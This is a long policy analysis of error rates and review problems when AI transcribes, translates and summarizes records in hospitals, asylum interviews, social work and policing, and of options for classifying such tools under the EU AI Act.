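AI clinical summaries are often very good, but results vary with the task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of these summaries, cites research in which AI summaries of medical records matched those of experts in 45% of cases and beat them in another 36%. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, AI summaries for doctors taking over a patient's care scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, while physicians' summaries scored 4.50.

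Katherine Goodman and two colleagues argued in a 2024 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* that even an accurate summary can push a doctor towards one diagnosis through which facts it includes and in what order.

Suppose a 60-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath. One summary of the patient's record begins with a long history of heart failure and mentions swollen ankles, which suggests that the heart failure is getting worse. Another begins with a ten-hour flight last week and a sore calf, which suggests a blood clot in the lung and needs different treatment. The record contains all four facts. A doctor who reads only the first summary might still think of a clot, but would have to ask about the flight, and could easily not ask when heart failure already seems to explain the symptoms.

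The argument is plausible and fits the experiments in which summaries shifted readers' opinions of products and health topics, but there is little direct evidence from medicine. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarization found only one that analysed the risk to patients.

The closest evidence comes from *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), which compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than notes by human scribes or by doctors working alone. Yet in visits with an AI scribe, the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe. Human scribes made no clear difference to those odds.

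A long list of minor symptoms might hide the one that needs treatment. The software might also record mild complaints that a doctor would rightly have left out, or doctors who choose to use scribes might treat patients differently anyway. The researchers matched similar visits but didn't assign the scribes at random, so the study can't separate these explanations.

### Translated discharge instructions

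Patients leaving hospital usually get written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. Early studies tested Google Translate on these instructions. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues found that it translated 92% of Spanish and 81% of Chinese sentences accurately. In 2021, Breena Taira and colleagues reported 94% accuracy for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite these figures as background to their own test in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026). Farsi is the closest of these languages to Dari.

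*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test on 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators and a Microsoft translation system each translated them into four languages. Other professionals then scored 148 short sections without knowing which version they were reading. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. One translation used "test tube" for the feeding tube in the child's nose, in an instruction for parents to check its position before each feeding.

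| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professionals | Whole instructions with an impactful error: AI | Whole instructions: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the system made impactful errors in as many sections as the professionals did. The difference for whole sets of instructions could be due to chance, but 34 sets are too few to rule out a real difference. In Somali, almost every family would have received instructions with at least one impactful error. More than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions also contained such an error, which is worse than one might expect.

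The Seattle hospital chose a specialized translation system over a general language model, partly because its staff feared that a language model would make up content. Its translations may be less accurate as a result. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short sets of instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of two sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none in any language.

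Zero harmful translations out of 12 is a good result, but 12 texts are too few to rule out frequent harmful errors. If ChatGPT-4 made a potentially harmful error in 22% of such texts, it would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 12. Wu and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024. Newer models have probably improved, but a hospital would still need results for each language it uses.

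Professional translation is often not a realistic alternative to AI translation. Martos and colleagues report that it commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in that language. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) notes that most such patients still get instructions in English, and that clinicians who try to translate them often use Google Translate without their hospital's approval.

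American rules require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical health texts. For Spanish, correcting a good draft should be much quicker than translating from scratch. For Somali, the review would have saved little time, because nearly every section of the Seattle translations needed correction. Giving families those translations without a review might be worse than giving them English, because parents who can't read the English instructions know to ask for help but may follow a wrong instruction in Somali.

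## How errors reach decisions in asylum, police, court and social work files

In asylum, police and social work cases, the person who decides often wasn't there when the applicant, witness or child spoke and has to rely on the file, unlike a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note after seeing the patient. The argument for a low risk tier assumes that a transcript or summary in the file doesn't materially influence the decision.

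### From the interview to the file

In Britain, asylum applicants explain their claim at a long interview, which the Home Office (the interior ministry) usually records and then has typed up. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which barristers wrote for the digital rights group, points out that the official who decides the claim may not have held the interview. An official who did not hold it knows the applicant's account only from the transcript, which can run to more than 50 pages, or from a summary of it.

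Suppose the transcript in the invented Afghan case omits the word "not". The interviewer may remember that the applicant denied seeing the abductor, but a decision-maker who wasn't at the interview has only the transcript. The decision-maker then writes in the refusal letter that the applicant claimed to have seen the man but could not describe him. If the applicant appeals, the judge reads that letter alongside a transcript that supports it, and the applicant's true account looks like a change of story. The Home Office keeps the audio and gives applicants access to it, so a lawyer can still prove the error. But the lawyer must first suspect it, and a Dari speaker must then find one syllable in a four-hour recording.

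### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office has tested software that summarizes these transcripts with a large language model. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a similar tool in the EU would probably be exempt if its summaries were neutral.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that the time fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

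Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, 23% (about six people) were still not fully confident in the remaining summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information.

The Home Office concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse, because its quality reviewers upheld a similar share of sampled decisions made with and without it. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the comparison provides little evidence of what happens when an official relies on a bad one. The comparison was also small, with 334 logged cases that used the tool and 95 that did not. If reviewers normally uphold 80% of decisions (a figure assumed for illustration), even a review of every logged case would probably have missed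 a fall in that share of less than about 9 percentage points.

None of the officials who gave interviews thought the summary had influenced their decision. But people are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them, as Wang and colleagues found with summaries of product reviews.

Ministers say both that the tool saves time and that officials still read all the evidence. The barristers doubt that both are true, since checking a summary against the whole transcript would use up the time saved. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because officials said the summary reminded them what a case was about, and a long text is quicker to read with an outline in mind. At 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed, 49 minutes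 is just about enough to read a 12,000-word transcript once, but it leaves no time to check the summary, and many transcripts are probably longer.

### The asylum tool after the pilot

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible. The known error rates since then look worse than in the pilot. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them. At a second stage, they re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. These figures aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists may have used different criteria.

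Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure that depends on an estimate of 70,000 cases in those months. The sample is still useful despite being a small share of the total. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first stage is probably between 17% and 28%. The more serious problem is that officials received nearly all the other summaries without a specialist checking them. At a failure rate of 15%, 70,000 summaries would include about 10,500 faulty ones.

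Some omissions don't count as failures. Illingworth, drawing on the Home Office's replies to information requests, explains that a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting an overview of the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it contains the most important facts, but a low score there doesn't make it fail. A summary of the Afghan interview that left out both police stops could therefore pass.

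Officials can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They either rarely notice faults or rarely report them. Applicants can't point out the faults instead, because the Home Office doesn't tell them about the tool or show them the summary.

There is also little sign yet of faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed decisions down.

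In an opinion published in March, the barristers concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully, partly because it had not followed the government's own guidance on AI. They also thought it might be breaching data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries of what they said. Nobody appears to have brought a court challenge by early December. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspector is considering an investigation. The Home Office told WIRED that officials use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information.

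### Social work records

Social workers have adopted AI transcription quickly, mostly to save time on paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches data and AI, interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, about tools that record a conversation and draft the official record from it. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, describes the results in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a CELCIS webinar.

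Many interviewees were enthusiastic, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years, but even the enthusiasts had found errors. One draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed them before filing the record. Other drafts focused on the weather or someone's pets when the important point was that the parents' intense arguments at home were distressing their child.

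Some interviewees checked their drafts line by line and saved no time as a result. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the council's system. None believed that their own records contained AI errors, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records, so at least some interviewees are probably wrong about their own work.

These records can matter for decades, because courts use them to make decisions about families, and adults who grew up in care ask to read them. Bruff says it is still unclear how much weight a court should give an AI-drafted record compared with one that a social worker wrote, and a judge may not know which kind it is. The Institute wants central government to make AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization. But Stephen Morgan, who runs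 social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the same webinar that managers there check that records "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial Intelligence". He wants each record to be personal to the child, which is sensible, but removing signs of AI drafting also means later readers are not warned that AI was used.

Morgan's staff reported saving up to nine hours a week in a pilot, and he considers their records more detailed than before. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that these tools may produce records as good as an overworked social worker's own notes, or better. That is quite possible, because a social worker who writes up a visit from memory days later will also make mistakes. But councils have mostly measured the hours saved. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the research, there is almost no systematic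 evidence on whether the tools make decisions better or fairer.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Some American police forces draft their reports with Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon. According to the digital rights group EFF, a version of ChatGPT turns the camera's audio into a written account, with bracketed gaps for the officer to complete. The software doesn't use the video, so if an officer sees a knife and doesn't mention it aloud, the knife won't be in the draft. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, had to add such details themselves and found that the software saved them no time.

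The audio is often poor too. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested Whisper on body-camera recordings. Whisper worked well for routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes the transcripts repeated phrases or missed key details. The study used two of the smaller Whisper models, so current products may be more accurate. Still, a violent arrest is harder to transcribe than a traffic stop and more likely to lead to a court case.

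The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, describes a test in which researchers gave 92 senior officers a set of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The reviewers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. They couldn't tell which reports were drafted with Draft One and did not rate those reports reliably better overall. They rated them less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

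This result is only suggestive. Accuracy was one of five qualities the reviewers scored, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038). If AI made no difference to any of five independent measures, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one would look significant. The scores also reflect how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it matched what happened. On speed, the ACLU cites one study that found no time saving from Draft One and another in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

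An error in a police document can help or harm the prosecution. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in England and Wales. If software adds a detail to a witness statement, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. If the defence then exposes the addition, it can discredit an honest witness and ruin a good case. More than 90% of criminal cases there end in magistrates' courts, which have no jury, so magistrates decide both whether a statement is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. If they rule a statement inadmissible, they must disregard something they have already read or heard. These scenarios are based on the rules of procedure, so they show how an error could affect a case but not how often this happens.

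### Whether reviewers notice errors

Every organization in these examples relies on someone checking the output. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, gives reason to doubt that such checks are enough.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid failed to give an alert, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, even though the instruments showed the problem to both groups. Students with the aid had evidently stopped checking the instruments as carefully. A caseworker with a summary might likewise read the transcript less carefully.

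Experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

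Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

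*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), by Biro and colleagues, is probably the experiment that most closely resembles checking a summary or a scribe's note. In a simulation, twenty family doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

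Fluent text is harder to check than the broken sentences that older translation systems produced. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, found that students had trouble correcting neural translations because the mistakes resembled human ones.

Officials deciding real cases have more at stake than participants in a simulation, and may check more carefully. But errors planted in a simulation are far more common than errors in a good product, and a caseworker who has found none in the last fifty summaries has little reason to expect one in the next.

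### What a reviewer cannot check

Even a careful reviewer can't catch an error without something to compare the text with. A caseworker who reads no Dari can tell whether the English is coherent, but not whether it matches what the applicant said. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru et al., 2023), doctors decided whether machine-translated discharge instructions were safe to give to patients. Translating the instructions back into the original language helped them detect harmful errors that an automatic quality score often missed. Translating back still wouldn't reveal a wrong guess at the gender of a Dari pronoun, because Dari uses the same word for "he" and "she".

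If an organization deletes the audio, the reviewer can check the draft only against memory. Privacy is a good reason to delete it, especially when the recording is of a child or a victim of violence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried AI transcription of calls and then stopped using it. It warns that officers are unlikely to correct a transcript properly, because they won't remember the whole conversation and checking the transcript against a recording takes a long time. The draft may also change what an officer remembers, which the ACLU counts among the problems that better technology can't solve.

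EFF found no meaningful way to audit how officers use Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports. In 2025 the tool did not keep its original draft, so if a report was wrong, nobody could tell whether the software or the officer had introduced the error. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because they leave no odd sentence for a reader to query. The social workers who complained about pets and the weather knew what the drafts had left out because they had been at the meeting. A judge who reads the finished record months later doesn't have that knowledge. Parker makes a related point about bias, which is that a social worker can spot a plainly false sentence more easily than a slight but persistent difference in how software describes men and women.

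### What helps reviewers

The most obvious improvement is to link each claim in a summary to the passage it came from. The Home Office's designers left source references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said it saved them little time as a result. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head tested such links on summaries of medical records in *Traceable Texts and Their Effects* (2024). Readers with links answered questions about the record faster, and they answered correctly far more often where the summary contained a fabrication.

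Links mainly help officials check what the summary includes. If the summary omits the checkpoint, there is no sentence about it to click on. Software could also shade every passage of the transcript that the summary doesn't draw on, so that an official could skim those passages for anything important. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 under torture. An index can miss a paragraph too, but the official would have to read the applicant's own words.

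Another approach makes reviewers do something before they can sign. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that places "INSERT" statements in the draft for the officer to deal with, which its developers intend as a safeguard against automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offers some support for this idea. In that study, making people think before accepting AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than showing them explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may discourage companies from selling them. An officer can also fill in every "INSERT" without rereading the sentences in between.

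The barristers also want the Home Office to show applicants the summary before it decides their claim. This is the best available check on omissions, because applicants know what they said and which parts mattered most. It would take time, and many applicants would need an interpreter to read the summary to them. Using machine translation instead would add another source of errors.

### How many errors survive review

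A rough calculation with assumed figures shows why small error rates add up over a long interview. Suppose the software processes an interview in 300 segments of a sentence or two, and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent and each segment has the same error rate $p$, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{300}$$

Suppose also that one error in ten concerns something the decision could depend on, and that reviewers catch half of those errors.

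| Type of error | Rate per segment | Interviews with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 1% | 95% |
| Consequential error | 0.1% | 26% |
| Consequential error that reviewers miss | 0.05% | 14% |

If an office holds 3,000 interviews a year, about 420 of them (14%) would still have a consequential error in the file. If its reviewers did as well as the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, who missed two-thirds of the errors, that share would rise to about 18%. To get the share below 1%, the office's reviewers would have to catch about 97% of consequential errors, far more than reviewers caught in any of these experiments.

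A consequential error doesn't always produce a wrong decision. Other evidence may outweigh it, or the official might have reached the same result without it. Some errors help the applicant.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because errors tend to cluster where the sound is bad or the speaker uses a dialect that the software handles poorly. Suppose all the consequential errors occur in one interview in ten, at ten times the average rate. Then only about 9.5% of interviews contain one before review, instead of 26%, but those that do have about three each. Review also helps the affected applicants much less, because even if reviewers catch half of the errors, 78% of the interviews in the bad group still contain at least one. Fewer interviews contain errors overall, but the harm falls mostly on a few people, who may well all speak the same dialect.

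Reviewers' mistakes can cluster too. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, a quarter would remain, and under the original assumptions about 7% of interviews would still contain a consequential error. But if both reviewers notice garbled sentences and neither notices a fluent sentence that has lost its "not", the second will find almost nothing that the first missed.

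## Whether the tier should change: arguments, options and three worked cases

Reviewers miss many errors in transcripts, translations and summaries, but that alone doesn't justify a higher risk tier. The duties of a high tier cost money, and some of them would do little about errors such as a dropped "not". The duties could also leave people without tools for which they have no better alternative. Companies, lawyers, digital rights groups and interpreters disagree on these points, and many of them have given the European Commission their views.

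### The arguments for a low tier

Most uses of these tools are harmless. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in July 2026 that software for drafting emails or improving the language of job advertisements should not be classified as high-risk, and few people would disagree. Annex III lists specific uses and already leaves out office email, so a stricter rule for asylum interviews wouldn't affect office email software.

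A better argument against a high tier is that it could take these tools away from people who would otherwise have no interpreter, or no record at all. If the duties make a translation product more expensive, the provider will probably first drop the languages with the fewest customers, and those languages tend to have the fewest interpreters too. The European Commission points out that high-risk systems remain legal if they meet the requirements. DIHK counters that the label still deters small companies, which fear penalties and lack the resources to comply.

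The International Federation of Translators (FIT) rejects the argument about access. According to FIT's *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting*, using a machine because no interpreter is available "does not fulfil the requirement to supply an interpreter". FIT's position is convincing where the law guarantees an interpreter, because a government shouldn't be able to escape the guarantee by hiring too few. It is less convincing in an emergency department at night, where the alternative to an app may be gestures. FIT represents more than 65,000 practitioners who could lose work to the software, and its paper has little on what happens to people when no interpreter comes.

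Humans also make serious errors. The court reporters in the Philadelphia study got only 82.9% of the words right, and court interpreters often change how a witness sounds. Imposing strict duties only on software could push an office towards using a less accurate human. EULITA, an association of legal interpreters and translators, responds that a qualified professional is responsible for the result, whereas software companies accept no liability for the output or limit their liability to the licence fee.

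Machine errors also repeat on a larger scale. An interpreter who always turns the Dari pronoun *u* into "he" affects their own interviews, perhaps 100 a year. Software that makes the same error affects all 3,000 interviews the office holds, and the office has no second interpreter whose different choice might reveal the problem. But one update can correct the software everywhere, which is much faster than retraining fifty interpreters.

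The last argument is that other laws still protect people. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2025) doubts that this is enough. Its example is software that selects interview transcripts and other evidence for a prosecutor to put before a judge. The judge still formally makes the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply, however much the selection influences the result. Nor does it apply when a caseworker makes a decision after reading an AI summary.

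The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This right is more useful here, but an applicant can't ask for a summary to be corrected without knowing that it exists.

Fair-trial law protects criminal defendants better than asylum applicants. FIT's objections to a Czech bill on foreigners' residence rely on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. But in *Maaouia v. France* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 does not cover decisions on the entry, stay and deportation of foreigners, so asylum applicants have to rely on other guarantees, such as the right to an effective remedy under EU law.

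### The dispute over material influence

Critics and industry both want the European Commission to clarify "material influence", but they want opposite results. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, thinks a system with material influence on decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the filter's conditions. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarizes the group's submission this way. CDT Europe also objects to draft examples that suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high tier, and it wants the guidelines to emphasize automation bias more.

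CDT Europe's rule would probably end the exemption in the asylum interview case, because an asylum claim can depend on a single word in the transcript.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry group, wants a threshold that such tools would not reach. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks for an objective test that excludes "standard tools like summarizing materials". BSA would also exclude any tool whose output needs substantive human interpretation, which would exempt almost every transcript and summary. The need for interpretation is a weak reason to exempt a tool. A caseworker can interpret "I saw who took my brother" carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the sentence is wrong.

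BSA has a stronger case on combined systems. It objects that the draft treats the developer of one component as the developer of the whole system. A small transcription company can hardly control what another firm's software does with its transcripts, so it makes more sense to hold responsible the company that combines the components.

DIHK finds "material influence" too vague for businesses to apply and would also consider how autonomous a system is. Autonomy is a poor guide to the risk of language tools. A speech recognizer that runs only when someone clicks a button has almost no autonomy, but it can still omit a "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence.

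BSA and DIHK both want leniency for honest mistakes about the filter. BSA proposes a transition period, and DIHK would penalize only deliberate misrepresentation. Some leniency seems fair while the guidelines are only a draft. But a provider that has never tested its product in Dari can sincerely believe it is harmless, so leniency should depend on whether the provider looked for errors.

These tools are a small part of the wider argument. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups also complained about general-purpose AI. On the other side, the digital rights group Access Now gives examples of high-risk migration technology in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), including border drones and the extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones. The group wants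 an outright ban on software that guesses a speaker's origin from their dialect. Its answers on migration don't mention transcription or translation tools, perhaps because it thought those less dangerous or didn't consider them.

### When the output becomes the official record

The most useful example from the bar council, CCBE, concerns arbitration, in which parties take a dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court. To save money, the parties agree to use AI to transcribe and translate all witness testimony instead of using a court reporter and a translator. CCBE answered "Unsure" both on whether this use was high-risk and on whether the filter would exempt it.

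Its reasoning was that transcribing and translating don't amount to interpreting facts for the tribunal, so the use seems to fall outside Annex III. But if people later treat the text as the "official record of the hearing", errors in it could affect how the tribunal interprets the facts, so the classification depends on how the text is used afterwards.

CCBE wrote this before the Commission published its draft. In Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), an arbitration lawyer interprets the draft to mean that a tool that transcribes a hearing is not high-risk. The draft's examples are about courts, but the lawyer argues that they apply to arbitration by analogy. On this view, the classification depends on what the software does, not on the transcript's later status.

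That gives providers a clear answer but doesn't remove CCBE's concern. Arbitration awards are binding, and parties usually can't appeal against a tribunal's findings of fact, so they may have no way to undo the effect of a bad transcript. Unlike asylum applicants, though, the parties chose the software and can hire their own experts to check it.

CCBE sees little or no risk when a judge uses AI to check a draft decision for mistakes in translation, spelling and grammar. The judge wrote the draft, knows what it should say and can reject any change. CCBE does object to outputs that other people will rely on, and to review that is only a formality. It wants reviewers to have enough time and information to reach their own view, and organizations to check that this review happens.

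### Why interpreters oppose unsupervised use

In March 2026, EULITA adopted the position that AI "should never be used for translation or interpreting" in legal settings unless a qualified professional who knows both languages checks the result. It accepts AI as an aid, for example when an interpreter prepares for an assignment. The machine errors it lists include turning affirmative statements into negative ones, the reverse of the error in the asylum interview. It also warns that software may struggle with speech affected by crying, fear or shock.

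A rule like EULITA's would deal with most of the errors in the invented case. A Dari speaker who checked the English against the recording could restore the missing "not" and would know that *u* can mean "she". But an office that uses software because it has too few Dari interpreters also has too few people to check the software. EULITA notes that professional revision costs money, so the saving may be smaller than buyers expect.

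FIT's best argument is about the right to object. The Czech bill would have let authorities use a "certified technical device" instead of an official interpreter, and the foreigner could have objected to an inaccurate interpretation only until the end of the conversation. FIT points out that usually neither the foreigner nor the officer speaks both languages, so neither can tell whether the machine has made a mistake. The right to object is therefore worth little, because the foreigner is unlikely to discover an error before the conversation ends.

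### Four options

The table compares four ways to classify transcription, translation and summarization.

| Option | What it would cover | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rule | Tools that judge credibility or suggest outcomes | Errors in plain transcripts, translations and neutral summaries | At most, a written assessment and registration |
| List the tasks as high-risk | All three tasks in sensitive areas such as asylum, policing and courts | Most hospital scribes | Full high-risk duties, even where little depends on the text |
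| Classify by the role of the output | Text that becomes the record or replaces the source | Roles that the provider did not foresee | Disputes about borderline cases |
| Add lighter duties | Errors that a buyer, reader or affected person can find | Errors that nobody notices | Storage, testing and time for corrections |

**Keeping the present rule** is the cheapest option and gives companies certainty. BSA welcomes that Annex III is exhaustive and that only a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, can change it. The weakness is that the exemption doesn't depend on accuracy. Yet the European Commission says on its page *Migration, asylum and border control management* that accuracy is particularly important in this area because the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on the outcome.

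**Listing the tasks** in Annex III is difficult because, under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within the annex's eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. Clinical record-keeping isn't among those areas, so the Commission couldn't add ordinary hospital scribes this way.

Point 7(c), by contrast, already covers asylum interview tools, but the filter exempts them. To change that by legislation, the Commission would have to delete or rewrite the condition on preparatory tasks, which would affect unrelated tools in all eight areas. Dropping the asylum example from the final guidelines, or narrowing it, would be much simpler. The Commission says it may update its examples over time. A new entry in Annex III would make more difference for courts and police, whose transcription tools are currently outside the list.

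The cost depends heavily on how many people use the product. Suppose a provider pays €330,000 for a new quality management system, the top of the range that CEPS estimated, spreads it over five years, and pays €71,400 a year to maintain it. The annual cost is

$$\frac{330{,}000}{5} + 71{,}400 = 137{,}400 \text{ euros}$$

That is about €46 per interview at 3,000 interviews a year, or about €1.40 at 100,000. Either figure is probably small compared with an interpreter's fee for a four-hour interview. But a company that serves one small office in one rare language might process only 100 interviews a year and would have to charge €1,374 for each.

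Some requirements would also help applicants more than others. The questionnaire that Access Now answered lists the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Applicants would benefit from accuracy testing, which could show that a recognizer handles Dari badly, and from the rule that deployers must in certain cases tell affected people about the system. Neither a cybersecurity review nor human oversight by someone who doesn't know Dari would catch a translation that drops the word "not".

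**Classifying tools by the role of their output** would reflect the bar council's concern. A tool would be in the high tier if its output becomes the official record, or if the decision-maker uses it instead of the source. The similar test in the American federal rule is whether the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision.

The AI Act makes this difficult because a provider has to classify a system before selling it, and often can't know how the output will be used. The provider could state whether its product is suitable for producing official records. An office that used a product declared unsuitable for that purpose would then take on the provider's duties, as customers already do when they turn a general tool into a high-risk one. Some cases would remain unclear, but an office can more easily judge whether anyone will make a decision from the text without consulting the source than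 whether a tool has material influence.

**Lighter duties** would apply without the full high-risk procedure. The three most useful would be to keep the original text or recording, publish error rates by language, and let affected people correct the record.

Keeping the source recordings takes little storage. At 64 kilobits a second, which is good enough for speech, a four-hour interview takes up about 115 megabytes, and 3,000 of them would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Security and privacy are the bigger concerns, because a stolen recording of someone describing torture is worse than a stolen transcript. Deleting recordings on a fixed date after the last possible appeal would limit that risk.

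Publishing error rates requires more work. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that a tool makes consequential errors in no more than a share $p$ of passages. If the tester finds no such errors, the number of passages $n$ that they need to check follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 0.1\%$, that is about 3,000 passages, or ten interviews of 300 passages each. Because errors cluster around particular speakers and bad recordings, the tester should take a few passages from each of many interviews instead of using ten whole ones. Checking that many passages is feasible for one language but a lot of work for fifty. EULITA similarly recommends a pilot study for each relevant language combination before any new system goes into use.

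A right to correct the record works only if it avoids the problem with the Czech bill. People need to hear the text in their own language and have enough time and access to the recording, and even then they will miss some errors.

The AI Act has no tier with these duties, so making them compulsory would require new legislation. But a public office can already write all three into its own procedures and contracts.

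Combining classification by role with lighter duties looks best. Classifying by the output's role separates an asylum transcript from lecture captions, whereas classifying by task would group them together as transcription. The lighter duties directly address the ways errors go uncorrected. Full high-risk duties would then make sense where the output is effectively the only record and the person relying on it can't read the source.

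### Five questions about a particular use

Someone judging a particular use can ask five questions. The first four concern how likely somebody is to catch an error, and the last concerns how bad the result would be. An office can answer them before it has an error rate, though they don't replace one. They overlap with the factors the European Commission must consider under Article 7 before adding a use to Annex III, which include whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome and how much power the deployer has over those affected.

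| Question | Lecture captions | Asylum interview | Hospital AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output the only record? | No | In practice, often yes | Yes, once the hospital deletes the audio |
| Does anyone keep the source? | Often, as a video | Yes | It varies |
| Can the reviewer read or understand the source? | Yes | No | Yes |
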